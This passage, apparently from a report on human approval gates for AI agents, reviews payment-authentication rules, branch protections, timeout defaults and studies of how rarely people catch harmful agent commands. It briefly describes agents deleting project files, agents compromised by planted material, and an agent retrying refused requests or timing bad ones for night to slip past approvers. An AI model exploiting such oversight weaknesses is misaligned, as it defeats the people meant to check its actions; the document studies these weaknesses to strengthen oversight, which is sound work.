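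EU law requires banks to tie a payer's approval to the specific payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers online payments that require strong authentication, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and tie the authentication code to both. It may accept the code only once, and any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid. It must also protect the integrity of what the payer sees throughout the process. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named payees. The rule prescribes no particular technology, so a bank may use one-time passwords or digital signatures (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The EU is replacing the legislation behind this rule. The Council adopted its position on the successor regulation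 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026).

Binding an approval to the amount and the recipient gives a payment much of the protection it needs, because a thief mostly gains by changing one of those two fields. Agents' actions have no such short list of fields to protect. An email can do harm through a hidden recipient or the wrong attachment, and a shell command through a single character, so approval of an agent's action has to be bound to every argument.

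### Protected branches and deployment approvals

Software teams used approval gates long before they used agents. One example is the protected branch, a version of the code that nobody can change without meeting conditions the team has set. Typically, a programmer or an agent proposes a change, and the hosting service merges it only after a reviewer approves. The service enforces this condition, so it applies no matter which harness the agent runs in.

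The binding takes little extra work here, because Git, the system most teams use to track versions, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and history. On GitHub, the largest hosting service, teams still have to turn on the setting that makes approvals lapse when someone adds changes to a proposal. Without it, approval for a two-line fix can carry over to whatever the agent adds afterwards, as in the example of the edited refund.

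The target can change too. A proposal that a reviewer approved on Monday may merge on Thursday into a branch that others have since altered, and two changes that work separately can fail together. Teams can require each proposal to be up to date with the branch before it merges. This serves the same purpose as the version number in the binding formula, but it means repeated testing on a busy project.

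A deployment approval comes later, when new code is about to reach the live system. The release process pauses until a named reviewer approves. GitHub lets teams bar whoever started a deployment from approving it, but this helps only if the agent has its own account. If the agent works under its user's login, GitHub cannot tell the agent's approval from the user's.

### Why silence should mean no

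Every request needs a deadline, and the gate needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after a day. In another Cloudflare example, the workflow stops after seven days and does not take the action. A reasonable wait depends on the work, but in these designs the action does not run just because time has passed.

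Silence is weak evidence of what the approver thinks, because the manager may be asleep or may have dismissed the notification by accident. If silence counted as approval, a broken notification service would approve every refund, and an agent would have its best chance of getting a bad refund through at night. A wrongly blocked refund is also easier to correct than a wrongly paid one, since the agent can propose it again in the morning, while the shop may never recover money it has paid out.

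The Model Context Protocol distinguishes a refusal from a dismissal, in which the user closes the window without choosing. The gate should hold the action in both cases and pass the difference on to the agent. After a refusal, the agent should drop or change the proposal, but after a dismissal or a timeout, someone may still want the action to go ahead.

WorkOS advises against automatically retrying an expired request, because circumstances may have changed, and recommends returning the matter to whatever started the task. It treats a refusal as final unless the user restarts the process. Otherwise, an agent could repeat a refused request until someone carelessly approved it.

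Waiting for a reply can sometimes cause harm. If an agent that monitors a company's servers detects a break-in at 3 am, leaving a machine connected until someone answers could do far more damage than disconnecting it unnecessarily. The company can handle this with a standing rule that allows the agent to disconnect that kind of machine without asking. Someone has then considered the action and accepted the risk in advance, which would not be true if the agent simply treated a lack of response as approval.

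## Do people read security warnings and permission dialogs?

An approval gate can tie a manager's approval to one exact refund, but the manager may still approve it without reading the amount. Researchers have studied how people respond to security prompts since the mid-2000s, mostly in browsers and on phones, and the results vary widely. In 2013, users clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

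Some of this variation depends on what triggers the prompt. A browser shows a malware warning when it detects a specific sign of danger. A phone shows a permission dialog whenever an app requests access to something sensitive, and most of those apps are harmless. An agent's approval request is usually closer to the permission dialog, because the gate holds every refund above $500, however ordinary.

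### Warnings in everyday browsing

In early laboratory studies, most participants clicked past security warnings, as Akhawe and Felt recount in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). In 2006 Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell genuine websites from fakes. When a warning about a site's security certificate appeared, 15 of them quickly clicked past it without reading, and only one could later report its contents. In a 2009 experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, between 55% and 100% of participants went past such warnings, depending on the browser and the site. But when Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated that experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click, because they either felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

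Akhawe and Felt studied ordinary browsing instead. They counted responses to 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013, using data from people who shared usage statistics with Google or Mozilla.

| Warning | Share that users went past |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 7.2% |
| Firefox, phishing (a site built to steal passwords) | 9.1% |
| Chrome, phishing | 18.0% |
| Chrome, malware | 23.2% |
| Firefox, insecure connection | 33.0% |
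| Chrome, insecure connection | 70.2% |

Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list of dangerous sites that was very rarely wrong, so the share of warnings that users obeyed is close to the share of real threats they avoided. For Firefox, it was above 90%. But these users had an easier job than most approvers, because the browser had already found the danger and they only had to believe the warning. A manager looking at an ordinary refund request has to find the problem.

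Warnings about insecure connections, often called SSL warnings after the encryption protocol, are wrong much more often. They appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, which can happen because an attacker on the network is impersonating the site or because the owner let a certificate expire. Sunshine and colleagues found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered false warnings. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which warnings were correct, so the 70.2% for Chrome is not the share of correct warnings that users ignored.

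The gap between the two browsers also comes partly from how warnings were counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back at the warning on one site but continues past it on another, which she visits nine times. Firefox would record that she went past one warning out of two, and Chrome nine out of ten, although she made the same choices. Chrome also didn't let users go past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, and its figure excludes those warnings. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

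Many people decided quickly. Of the users who went past Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of these warnings. But a fifth of the people who reached Firefox's final dialog unticked a box that would have made their exception permanent, so at least some were thinking about what they were doing. Technical skill didn't seem to help much. Users of Linux and of test versions of the browsers, who are probably more expert than average, often went past warnings at higher rates than other users.

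### More obedience without more understanding

Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). The redesign replaced the technical wording with a short, plain text, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and moved the option to proceed to a grey link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". For a month in mid-2014, the researchers randomly assigned users of pre-release versions to the old warning or one of three new ones.

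With the old warning, 30.9% of users turned back. The new text raised this only to 32.1% in the old layout, but to 58.3% in the new layout. Slightly fewer users turned back when the background was yellow instead of grey, though the team had expected yellow to help. After Google released the new design to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty explains little of the improvement.

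People did not understand the new warning much better than the old one. In a separate survey, respondents read the text of a warning and were asked whether ignoring it while checking email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their email. The correct answer, that a hacker might read their email, was chosen by 49.2% of those who saw the new text and 37.7% of those who saw the old. Guessing would have produced about the same result as the new text. Most respondents also greatly overestimated how much data they would expose by ignoring a warning on one website.

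In an approval gate, a layout that steers people towards refusal can catch more bad requests, but it probably also increases false refusals, because it gives the approver no new way to tell bad requests from good ones. False refusals are acceptable for web pages, since users can often find the same information elsewhere, but a finance manager who refused 60% of legitimate refunds would soon anger customers.

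### Permission dialogs

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions once, after the user pressed "Download". The user had to accept the whole list or give up the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. About 42% of the laboratory participants did not know permissions existed, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

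A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail an occasion when the permissions list had led them to cancel an installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing reviews. This wouldn't reliably work for an approval gate, because each request usually goes to one person and nobody else sees it before the action runs.

Windows users did not do much better with User Account Control (UAC) consent dialogs. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied and interviewed 45 users. All of them worked in administrator accounts, and 69% did not use UAC correctly.

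People may skip reading dialogs partly because they have learned what a dialog normally requires of them. For *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent request. Polite wording and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to agree, contrary to what research in social psychology suggested. People also accepted more blindly the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of licence agreements had trained people to click "accept" to get on with what they were doing. Wording that departed from this pattern may have made them pause.

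### Approving a login on a phone

The most widely used out-of-band approval is probably the login prompt that follows a password. The service sends a notification to the user's phone, and a tap on "approve" completes the login. The user only has to judge whether they are trying to log in at that moment, which is easy.

People still approve logins they did not start. In September 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems tried repeatedly to log in. The approval channel worked correctly throughout. Each attempt sent a request to the contractor's phone, and by Uber's account the contractor eventually accepted one. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate, except that here the attacker caused the requests deliberately.

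Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request the first time they get one unexpectedly. If an attacker has the passwords of 200 employees, and each employee has a 1% chance of approving, the probability that at least one approves is 87%.

The usual remedy is number matching, in which the login screen displays a short number that the user must enter on their phone to approve the login. A user who isn't logging in has no number to enter, so they can't let an attacker in with a tired or absent-minded tap. In May 2023 Microsoft began requiring number matching for everyone who approves logins through notifications in its Authenticator app. An attacker can still get in by persuading the user to enter a number the attacker supplies, but a well-timed notification is no longer enough.

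Number matching works well for logins because a login is legitimate if the person who approves it also started it. That test doesn't apply to agents' actions, since the manager did not start the $4,200 refund. Copying a number from the request would prove only that the manager had opened the request.

### Habituation

Several mechanisms can lead a careful person to approve a request without examining it. They often occur together, but a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

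Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated stimulus. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues observed it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood flow to track brain activity. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures. People habituated less to polymorphic warnings, which changed their appearance each time they were shown. *From Warning to Wallpaper* reports the same advantage in scans of 25 people and in a test with 80 others on their own computers that used mouse movements to measure attention.

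A fall in brain activity is weak evidence of bad decisions on its own, because people may need less effort to recognise something they have just seen. Behaviour is stronger evidence. In a field experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) showed people permission warnings over three weeks. Adherence to the standard warnings fell substantially, while adherence to the polymorphic ones fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. According to the BYU Marriott School of Business (2018), where several of the researchers worked, small changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time. In an earlier study, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) followed participants through a five-day working week, and the polymorphic design kept its advantage throughout.

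Akhawe and Felt's browser data fit this account. The most common SSL error in Chrome, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, made up 56% of the warnings. Half of the users who clicked through this warning did so within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the much rarer expired-certificate warning.

Varying the appearance of approval requests would be easy to try. However, three weeks is a short test, since an approver may see such requests every working day for years. Varying the appearance could also weaken the trusted path, because people who are used to a dialog that looks different each time may find an imitation harder to spot.

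### Habituation to similar dialogs

A person can be habituated to a warning they have never seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this in an online experiment. Participants repeatedly saw a non-security notification, then a single security warning. Habituation to the notification carried over to the warning, so participants paid less attention to it and obeyed it less often. The effect was stronger when the two looked more alike. General fatigue would not explain why similarity mattered, because a tired person should respond less to everything, whatever it looks like.

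In December 2025, Vance and colleagues published three more experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI, under the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*. Habituation again spread less when the warnings looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different response.

So limiting the number of approval requests is not enough. Even if a company's agent sends only one request a week, the approver may dismiss or approve it automatically if it looks like the dozens of meeting reminders and delivery updates on the same phone. A designer can make the request more distinct by giving it a layout that no other notification on the device uses, or by requiring a different action, such as a slide instead of a tap.

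### Missing what is rare

People also overlook things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Habituation to a repeated image cannot explain this result, because the pictures kept changing. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner and answer more readily that nothing is there. A polymorphic dialog, which changes its appearance each time, would therefore do little to prevent this. An approver could read every request and still stop checking too early because the last two hundred were fine.

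Reading a refund request is a different task from searching a picture, so the 30% isn't a forecast for approvers. But approvers work under conditions that are at least as unfavourable. Harmful requests may be much rarer than one in a hundred, and approvers often don't know what a harmful request would look like, whereas the observers knew they were looking for tools. The problem also gets worse as agents improve, because approvers who see fewer bad proposals have less reason to expect one.

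### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Sometimes people ignore warnings because reading them isn't worth the time. Herley argued this in a 2009 paper on why users reject security advice. By his estimate, if people spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the cost of their time would be about a hundred times all the losses from phishing. Akhawe and Felt also note that it may be rational to click through false SSL warnings.

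A rough version of the calculation is short. Reading a request is worthwhile if

> p × r × L > c

where p is the probability that the request is harmful, r is the chance that reading would reveal the harm, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of reading. Suppose that reading takes 20 seconds and the person's time is worth $30 an hour, so c is about 17 cents. If a harmful request would cost $200 and careful reading would catch half of them, reading pays only when more than one request in 600 is harmful. If the loss would be $10,000, it pays at one in 30,000.

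The person who answers may not bear the loss. If an employee spends the 20 seconds but the employer would lose the $10,000, reading can be worthwhile for the company but not for the employee. The employee may also have no way to know p, and a long run of harmless requests suggests that it is close to zero.

This kind of neglect has a different remedy from habituation. A bright new layout might make people look at a dialog again, but if the dialog is still nearly always wrong, they will soon relearn that they can ignore it. People who neglect prompts for good reason should start reading them if the prompts become more accurate, or if they can see at a glance which ones involve large losses. They can't see this if a gate sends the same dialog for deleting a temporary file and for deleting a customer database.

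### Prompts that people do heed

Firefox's malware warnings were nearly always right and filled the page, and users usually lost little by obeying them. We can't tell from counts of everyday browsing how much each of these advantages mattered. The evidence for layout is firmer because Felt, Ainslie and colleagues assigned the designs at random. Requiring extra clicks is less effective. It raised adherence by 2% to 15% in the studies that Felt, Ainslie and colleagues cite, but in Firefox, 84% of people who made the first two clicks towards an insecure site also made the third.

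Putting the specific reason in the main text also seems to help. Chrome's SSL warning showed the error in its main text, and the share of users who continued ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for an unrecognised issuer. Firefox showed the error only in a later dialog, and the type of error made little difference to whether users continued. In these data, it is hard to separate how common an error is from how well people understand it, but a reason that appears only after someone has decided can hardly affect the decision.

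A prompt also has an advantage when it relates to what the user is doing. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) analysed 28 days of permission prompts from more than 100 million installations of Chrome on desktop computers. Users allowed about two thirds of requests for the camera or microphone, which often come up when someone wants to join a call, but only a small share of requests to send notifications. They allowed 27% of requests for their location when they had clicked or typed on the page in the previous five seconds, and 9% when they had not. For the four most common permissions, 84% of prompts appeared without any such action.

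Across those four permissions, users ignored 42.7% of the prompts, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%. Many users apparently paid little attention, but an ignored prompt in Chrome gives the website no permission. On early Android, a user who kept tapping without paying attention granted every permission on the list. The effect of inattention therefore depended on which outcome took the least effort.

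Harbach also surveyed Chrome users just after they had responded to a prompt. Of those who had allowed access, 73% gave at least one reason that Harbach classed as rational, such as trust in the site or a need for the feature, and 17% gave at least one problematic reason, such as wanting the pop-up to go away. These figures probably overstate how carefully people decide, because only about 1% of the people invited took part, and people who explain a quick decision afterwards may give a better reason than the one they had.

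### Asking less often

If most prompts are unwanted, the software can show fewer of them. *"Shhh...be Quiet!"* (Bilogrevic et al., 2021) reported that 74% of Chrome's permission prompts were about notifications and that desktop users granted 10% of these. Chrome began to replace some of these prompts with a small label beside the address bar, which users could click or ignore.

*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning model that decides when to quiet a permission prompt. It runs on the user's computer and uses past choices and other signals to predict whether the user is likely to agree. The researchers evaluated it on more than 20 million prompts from June 2023. The model decided how to show 43% of the notification prompts and quieted 96% of those. Users granted about 1% of the quieted requests, which the researchers report as a precision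 of 99%.

That figure may overstate the model's accuracy. In a survey of 13,109 users who had just received a quieted prompt, 51% had not noticed it, and some of them might have agreed to a normal prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the measure reflects whether people are able to grant a request as well as whether they want to. In the same survey, 25% of the users who were asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request after all, and only 40% picked a useful first step for doing so. Still, 84% found the quieting at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it.

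Google is extending the approach. In July it announced that Chrome 155 would replace the prominent notification prompt on Android with a smaller one that lets people continue browsing, according to Android Authority (2026). Missing the smaller prompt does little harm, because a website usually works without notifications. But when an approver overlooks a quiet request from an agent, the agent's task stops until somebody answers.

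## How well do people judge what an agent asks to do?

Studies of browsers and phones can only suggest how people will respond to an AI agent. Since 2025, researchers have also tested people on agents' own proposals and actions, including harmful ones. People caught between about 9% and about 66% of the harm, depending on the study. The largest controlled experiment, by Anthropic, produced one of the lowest figures.

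### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

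Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Low stakes probably explain some of this. The testers were not working on their own code, and losing a throwaway project would not have hurt them. Some may have recognised the danger and approved anyway to get on with the task. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

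Low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were equally low throughout. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, because someone who approves without reading gets through more prompts in an hour. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so part of the fall could be due to which testers were still answering prompts by then.

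Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, often for reasons unrelated to danger. If the testers refused routine commands at a similar rate, those who refused 5% of dangerous commands late in a session were barely distinguishing between the two.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and published the experiment in the announcement that made its own automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. Willison accepted that people who must constantly click "OK" will not behave safely, but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

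Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the catch rate of one in seven. This advice makes sense if the number of prompts is the main problem, because someone who reviews three database changes a week faces far fewer prompts than a tester who has reached the fifty-first.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March 2026. The company takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. They may well do so, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show it. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9% of them.

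The table works this out for 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Catches all harm, but fussy | 100 | 2,900 | 97.0% |
| Catches as little as the testers did | 14 | 2,986 | 97.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Two reviewers have a 97% approval rate. Nearly all the requests they refuse are harmless, so the rate mostly reflects how often they turn down harmless requests.

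In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many of the refusals, which made up 3% of decisions, were therefore probably meant to redirect the agent. So the rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% need not mean that people became more careless. Newer models may have proposed fewer steps that users wanted to change.

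Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, but 3% of single actions. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible, since a plan arrives at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants done. But a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan involves 16 choices, and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Both figures are therefore possible even if users are no more critical of each choice in a plan than of each single action. Either way, the comparison shows that Claude Code's users don't simply approve whatever the agent puts in front of them.

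### Requests that nobody sees

An approval rate counts only the prompts that appear, and many users have reduced how many they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

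Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some time switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. These choices lower the real catch rate because users can't refuse requests they never see. If harmful commands were spread evenly over all sessions and users refused 13.6% of those they saw, switching off prompts in a quarter of sessions would reduce the overall catch rate to about 10%, and allow rules would lower it further.

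Users who stop answering prompts sometimes still pay attention. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. Wu and colleagues point out that, in the same usage records, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some apparently supervise the agent instead of approving each action. This works when the agent gradually goes wrong, because the user can stop it and repair the work, but a deletion that takes half a second is finished before the user can interrupt.

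Missing reviews also appear in accounts of real damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or that had a flaw which could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most are bug reports from GitHub. The researchers read 100 reports to develop a set of causes, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

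In 105 of the reports, a failure of user review contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, a prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (a few reports involved both). One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved some permanent loss.

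These counts can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because refusing a dangerous command usually prevents damage and so leaves no report, and nobody knows how many sessions ran without incident. Among the failures, users had waived review more than twice as often as an uninformative prompt had made it ineffective. For users who had turned prompts off, fewer or better prompts would have helped only by persuading them to leave prompts on. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, and that frequent prompts that explain little drive people to allow everything.

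### How developers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some looked at only one part, such as the file name or the command's title.

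Most survey respondents said they vary their attention with the risk. About 77% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Several interviewees pay less attention when the agent works in an isolated environment, which is reasonable because a mistake there does less harm. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work.

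Because of this, Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past approvals. If a user allows the same kind of action forty times, the software may infer that the user wants it allowed from then on. But the user may have been tired or in a hurry, and may have made a real decision only once or not at all.

Surveys of this kind probably make people look more careful than they are, because it is easy to tick a box that says "I read requests carefully". In the same study, 73% of survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. However, the two groups were different people and answered in different ways.

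Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful than others when approving an agent's actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful code reviewers, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review cannot make up for a careless approval, because an agent that reads a password file or deletes a folder while working may leave no trace of it in the finished code.

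Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line records of what a change adds and removes) were less likely to let through four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Another possible explanation is that people who read diffs are careful about everything.

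Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These findings are self-reported, and the researchers had to cut the sample from 583 submissions to 203 to remove careless and suspicious responses. Still, they give little support to the idea that an organisation can fix careless approval by telling people about the risks.

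### When people expect threats

People do much better when they know what they are looking for. Wauters, a software developer, published a browser game in which the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports the results of more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them.

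The type of threat made a large difference.

| Type of threat | Share that players missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players usually stopped a command that would visibly wreck the machine, but they missed quiet access to credentials three times as often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never let an agent have sensitive data. The survey respondents and the players were different people, but the comparison suggests that such a rule is of limited use to someone who doesn't recognise when a request would break it. Players also missed threats about twice as often when a familiar name concealed what would run, even though the game displayed the contents just above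 the prompt.

Some players had a high catch rate because they refused nearly everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players blocked the routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time, and a harmless change to where the project downloads its packages 59% of the time. In real work, each of these refusals would interrupt the agent, and the user might come to see caution as a nuisance.

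Players split almost evenly on one command, with 46% letting the agent read a file of personal settings for the command line. Some developers store passwords in that file and others keep nothing sensitive there, so the right answer depends on whose computer it is. A real approver would know what the file contains, an advantage that no game or test environment offers. Any measured catch rate therefore depends partly on what the experimenter chose to count as harmful.

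Players got better over the first few commands and worse towards the end. Wauters sees some sign of fatigue in the decline, but notes that players may have rushed as time ran out. The game lasts a few minutes, which is too short to establish whether fatigue was the cause.

### Watching an agent at work

Some agents control a web browser and ask the user only before certain steps, so a person overseeing them has to notice trouble as well as answer questions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. They built 16 sites, each with one manipulation. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched the agent in a recorded video; letting it play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.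 The participants didn't know the study was about manipulation.

Overseers avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 sites, equally often on four where nobody fell for it, and less often on two. Averaged over the sites, overseers avoided it 85% of the time, compared with 72% for people working alone. The agent may be responsible for much of this difference. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator by itself on the same tasks, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

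Those five sites are the closest thing in the study to an approval gate.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

On these sites the average rose from 33% to 54%, so oversight helped, but nearly half of the manipulations still succeeded. Only about 11 people saw each site in each condition, so one person's choice moves a figure by roughly nine points, and the drop for registration could easily be chance.

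Overseers often succeeded without spotting the trick. Many stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Overseers reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to attentional tunnelling, in which people look only at the path the agent has taken. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones."

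### Why the measured rates differ

Three other experiments help explain the range. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), half of the proposals were harmful, and people with a conventional prompt refused 45% of the harmful ones. In Yan's experiment, people who answered a prompt for each of an agent's 18 actions refused about 60% of the seven that went beyond the task. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people ordinary work, such as choosing a job candidate with an agent's help, after planted material or a tampered tool had compromised the agent. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, though noticing an attack is not quite the same as refusing a request.

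| Who decided | How common harm was | What they knew | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players of the browser game | 34% of commands | They were looking for threats | 66% |
| People asked about each action | 7 actions in 18 | They were supervising an agent | 60% |
| Overseers, on the five sites where the agent asked | Every site | They were not told about manipulation | 54% |
| People with a conventional prompt | Half of proposals | They were reviewing requests | 45% |
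| Testers in coding sessions | One command per session | They were in a coding study | 13.6% |
| People working with a compromised agent | Every scenario | They had a job to finish | 8.6% noticed |

Even a reviewer who never gets tired should judge the same command differently depending on how common harmful commands are. Suppose a command has a slight oddity that is ten times as common among harmful commands as among harmless ones. In the game, where 34% of commands were threats, the odds that this command is harmful are 0.34/0.66 × 10, or about five to one, a probability of 84%. If only one command in 1,000 is harmful, the same oddity raises the probability to only 1%. A sensible player would therefore refuse the command, while a sensible developer who noticed the same oddity might well approve it. This means that a catch rate from an experiment with many threats can't be applied to ordinary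 work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* acknowledges that habituation would become the main risk if violations were rare.

People's expectations also matter, and so does whether reviewing is their main task. Players of the game refused 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. The players only had to judge commands, and knew that some were traps. The testers had code to finish, and had to answer the prompts before they could finish it. The two studies also differed in how common the threats were, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed. But the harm was plain in both, so unclear danger is unlikely to explain a gap of about 75 percentage points.

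Clarity matters more within a single study. In the game, the threefold difference between types of threat arose among players who all had the same warning and the same time limit. The participants whom Li and colleagues tested probably did worst because they had no reason to expect an attack, and because the attack was in material they had delegated to the agent to avoid examining it themselves.

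A developer who answers routine prompts works under conditions closer to the testers' than to the players'. Harmful requests are probably much rarer than one per session, nobody announces them, and the prompts continue for months. However, the developer has more to lose and knows the project better than any tester could. Even so, the catch rate for routine prompts is more likely to be near 14% than near 66%, though confirming this would require a test on people's own projects. These experiments are much weaker evidence about how well a manager would judge two requests a week, each concerning money or records that the manager is responsible for.

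## What should the approver be shown?

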